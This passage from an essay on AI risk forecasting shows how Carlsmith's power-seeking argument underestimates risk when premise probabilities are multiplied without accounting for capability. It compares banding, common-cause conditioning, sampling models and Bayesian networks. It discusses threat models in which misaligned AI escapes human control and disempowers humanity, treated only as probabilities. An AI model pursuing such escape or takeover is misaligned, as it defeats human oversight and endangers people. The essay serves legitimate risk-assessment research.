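A forecaster raises the threshold by rewriting premise 1 to require stronger systems, then estimating the later premises for those systems only. In the example, excluding the low band cuts premise 1 from 65% to 32.5%, because only half of the futures with APS systems have systems above that band. The later premises become more likely, with misalignment now averaging 60%, deployment 80% and disempowerment 70%.

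Tightening the definition has to lower the probability of premise 1, because some futures meet the old definition but not the new one. A forecaster who keeps the 65% is still counting those futures. The drop can be large. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then.

Multiplying the new averages gives 8.3%, much closer to 9.1%. The correlation shrinks because the curves are flatter in the upper part of the range. Disempowerment varies by 25 percentage points between the middle and high bands, compared with 75 across all three. Capability itself may vary just as much as before, as it would under an exponential distribution.

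The main drawback is that the estimate no longer includes the risk from weaker systems. That risk is only about a quarter of a percentage point here, but in the earlier example where caution grew strongly with capability, the low band accounted for a quarter of the total risk. The forecaster can include it by running the argument separately on each side of the new threshold, which gives an estimate of 8.5%.

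The estimate also depends on where the forecaster puts the dividing line. Separating the high band from the other two gives only 7.6%, because the low and middle bands differ so much from each other. Using more bands would help, as using more classes did in Cochran's calculations.

As of late 2026, Premise 1 is true or nearly true, so conditioning on it excludes very few futures. A stricter threshold, such as AI doing almost every job better and more cheaply than people, has the further advantage of excluding many more.

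### Capability as an explicit variable

The most direct method is to estimate the probability of every premise at each level of capability, multiply the probabilities within each level, and then average the products, weighting each by the probability of its level. This method gave the correct answer in the three-band example.

Experts can supply some of the numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a study in which researchers showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of difficulty, the researchers asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Plotted against task difficulty, the answers form a response curve.

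A similar survey could ask about misalignment or disempowerment, but the answers would be less reliable. Security specialists have seen many attacks succeed and fail, but nobody has seen a vastly superhuman system try to take over, so there is least evidence at the capability levels where the estimates matter most.

It also treats capability as a single quantity. At a 2023 workshop on a computer model of Carlsmith's argument, participants wanted to divide "advanced capabilities" into more measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. With three skills at three levels each, a forecaster would have to consider 27 combinations. Even perfect capability curves would leave out the correlation due to governments' competence or the speed of progress.

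### The common cause as a premise

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith suggests a way to handle any common cause. If some underlying factor makes several premises true together, he says, a good version of the argument should turn it into a premise. For instance, if Trump's chance of winning the nomination really depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, forecasters should have asked about that directly. But Trump might also have won without being one, so the argument needs a second branch:

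P(catastrophe) = P(F) × P(catastrophe | F) + P(not F) × P(catastrophe | not F)

Let F be the claim that AI becomes vastly superhuman, which corresponds to the high band. Given premises 1 and 2, F has a probability of 20%, and premises 3 to 5 are all true in 56% of the futures where F holds. Those futures contribute 11.2 percentage points to the joint probability of premises 3 to 5. A forecaster who left out the futures where F is false would miss the remaining 7.3 points and put the total risk at 5.5%. Including both groups of futures, but multiplying the premises' average probabilities where F is false, gives the 7.6% in the table.

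When F is about capability, the arithmetic is the same as with two bands. The advantage is that F can also be about something else. Carlsmith told Soares that he hoped to try versions of the argument based on factors such as timelines, civilization's competence and how fast AI takes off, with a significant risk of catastrophe remaining even if the factor is absent. But adding factors quickly increases the number of estimates needed. Three yes-or-no factors create eight cases, so the forecaster would need 24 probabilities for premises 3 to 5, plus a probability for each case.

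Carlsmith also sketches an argument with only two steps. The forecaster first estimates the chance of AGI by 2070, then the chance that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are right that AGI would bring more than a certain risk of doom. This accounts for the correlations between all their opinions at once. But the second step nearly restates the conclusion, so it does little to help the forecaster reach one. The forecaster would also still have to estimate the risk if they are wrong.

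### Fewer premises

Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise argument (65%, 35% and 20%) combines premises 4 to 6 of the longer one into its last premise. He gives that premise 20%, while his separate credences for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 24.7%.

Merging steps can remove some of the error. A forecaster who judges damage and disempowerment together is more likely to picture the same system for both. In the three-band example, the probability that both premises are true is 5% in the low band, 45% in the middle band and 74% in the high band. The average is 31%, whereas multiplying the separate averages gives 26%.

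However, misalignment is also evidence about capability, so the figure should be 46%. A forecaster who forgets this update gets a total of 6.1%, and merging the steps then corrects only a quarter of the error. Someone with excellent judgment might go straight to 46%, but would have to do the whole calculation over capability levels intuitively.

The shorter argument also makes the correlation harder to see, because forecasters can give the same estimate while disagreeing about how much it depends on capability. Suppose two forecasters both give 20% to Carlsmith's last step. One thinks the probability is 20% at every level of capability. The other thinks it is 5% for systems that barely qualify and 80% for vastly superhuman ones, and considers the weaker systems four times as likely. If AI then becomes vastly superhuman, the first forecaster has no reason to change the estimate, while the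 second should raise it to 80%.

Another reason to merge the steps is that participants in the 2023 workshop found a trillion dollars of damage an awkward intermediate stage for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. But several also wanted to split the misalignment premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They pointed out that careful developers might have aligned systems while reckless competitors have misaligned ones, which would greatly affect whether humanity can defend itself.

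### What independent sampling leaves out

Some forecasters represent their uncertainty by giving each premise a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. As Carlsmith noted when he tried it, this method misses some kinds of correlation, because independent draws combine values that might never occur together.

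Suppose each of three premises has a probability of 30% in half of all futures and 70% in the other half.

| Product of the three | If the values move together | If the computer draws them independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 50% of draws | 12.5% |
| 6.3% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 14.7% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 34.3% | 50% | 12.5% |
| *Average product* | *18.5%* | *12.5%* |

Independent draws mostly mix high and low values, which partly cancel out, so results cluster in the middle and the extremes turn up in only a quarter of the draws. With six premises, all six values would be high in just one draw out of 64. The range of results looks reassuringly narrow because the method assumes that no single cause raises all the values at once.

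Independence also lowers the average here, because it removes the positive covariance between the premises.

The model discussed at the workshop, built with the modeling software Analytica, uses Carlsmith's six premises. It fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise and samples from these distributions independently. It has no variable for how far AI exceeds the APS threshold. Its developers acknowledge that the premises' values are probably correlated, but they don't model the correlation.

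When the developers widen the uncertainty around Carlsmith's numbers, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. They rightly warn that the lower median doesn't mean the world is safer, since the mean is the relevant probability. But the mean stays steady only because the premise probabilities are drawn independently. If they rose and fell together, more uncertainty would raise the mean.

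The 1.6% estimate that combines different people's answers also relies on independent sampling. It uses survey answers from 42 people, and each of its 5,000 simulations drew a random person's answer separately for each step. The survey assumed that someone builds AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe, so the result isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

The figure is also the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same simulations is 9.65%, and it is the better choice for someone who thinks one of the simulated worlds is real but doesn't know which. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 18%.

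In reply to a comment, the author also multiplied each person's own answers. The ordinary average was then about 17%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose to 2.3%. Missing survey answers may explain part of the difference. The difference also reflects correlation across people, which may be unrelated to capability. Still, mixing answers from different people reduced the ordinary average by more than 40%, so assuming independence substantially changed the result.

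### Adding time and causes

The same author later built a model of which comes first, an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated catastrophe. If people solve alignment first, a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI can no longer happen. The model draws the dates from survey answers, and about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved before an AI catastrophe. Accounting for the order of these events lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, although some of the difference moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war.

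In this model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk because researchers have more time to finish their work. But the probability of each step toward an AI catastrophe stays fixed at the survey average, so a system built in 2065 is no harder to stop than one built in 2030. The model leaves out growing capability, which would counteract the benefit of extra time.

Another forecaster used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events influence others. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The forecaster estimated a 1.7% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

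This network includes a common cause related to capability, the existence of a viable AI design with planning and strategic awareness. This event has a 65% probability by 2070 and influences whether AI has misaligned goals, can escape human control and has enough power to cause a catastrophe.

In the network's central figures for 2070, conditioning on a viable design removes most of the correlation between misaligned goals and escape from control. Across all futures, each has a probability of 44%. Multiplying these would give 19.5% for both together, but the network gives 30.7%, which implies a large correlation. Among futures with a viable design, each has a probability of 68%, and multiplying gives 46.2%, almost the same as the network's 47.2%.

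Conditioning on the design therefore removes nearly all of the correlation, as the optimistic view predicts, but this is because the forecaster's network includes only whether a viable design exists, not how capable it is. A vastly superhuman system and one that barely qualifies therefore have the same chance of escaping control. The small remaining correlation comes from whether people understand the environment in which they use the AI. The forecaster could represent the missing correlation by giving the design four states, one for no viable design and three for different levels of capability, but the table for misaligned goals would grow from four rows to eight.

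Touzet and colleagues review methods and don't estimate the risk themselves. They find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, and they recommend Bayesian networks and copulas. A copula is a function that links uncertain quantities while leaving the distribution of each unchanged. In a sampling model, it could make high draws for misalignment and disempowerment more likely to occur together. The forecaster would still have to decide how strong the link should be, and the copula wouldn't identify its cause.

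They also insist that a model's score on a capability test is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. One method they review calculates the probability of harm by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows. The first factor treats capability as present or absent, so, as with Carlsmith's premise 1, a forecaster who uses this formula should ask whether a stronger version of the capability would make both misuse and harm more likely.

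### When a rough check is enough

A more detailed model needs more invented numbers. A forecaster who struggles to defend 40% for disempowerment won't find it easier to defend separate estimates of 10%, 60% and 85%. The table for the final event in the Bayesian network has 32 rows, and the network's author describes some of its probabilities as placeholders. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

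This is a good reason to distrust the estimate's second decimal place, but leaving capability out also assumes that the covariance between the premises is zero. Zero is a poor guess, given the evidence that stronger systems would be harder to stop.

Some conclusions also depend less than others on the invented numbers. In the next table, the original response curves stay the same and only the probabilities of the bands change.

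| Low, middle and high bands | Multiplying the averages | Correct total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.4% | 6.4% | 1.9 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 5.1% | 9.1% | 1.8 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 7.3% | 11.8% | 1.6 |

The correct total nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the ratio between the two methods changes much less. Reversing the misalignment curve changes the ratio more, from 1.8 to about 0.8. A forecaster with limited time should therefore think harder about which way the curves slope than about the exact probability of each band.

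Two or three bands are enough to find out whether ignoring capability makes an estimate too low or too high, and roughly by how much. The forecaster can fill in the bands, compare the result with the simple product, and repeat the calculation with the least certain curve flat or reversed. If every version leads to the same decision, more detail won't help.

A small correction for capability can be worth making even when the estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, which could move it in either direction. But if the premises' probabilities rise together as capability increases, ignoring capability always makes the estimate too low.

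Adding bands is worthwhile when one band contributes most of the risk and covers very different systems. In the original example, the high band has 20% of the probability but contributes 61% of the risk. If it includes some systems with a 60% chance of taking over and others that would almost certainly succeed, the forecaster should split that band first.
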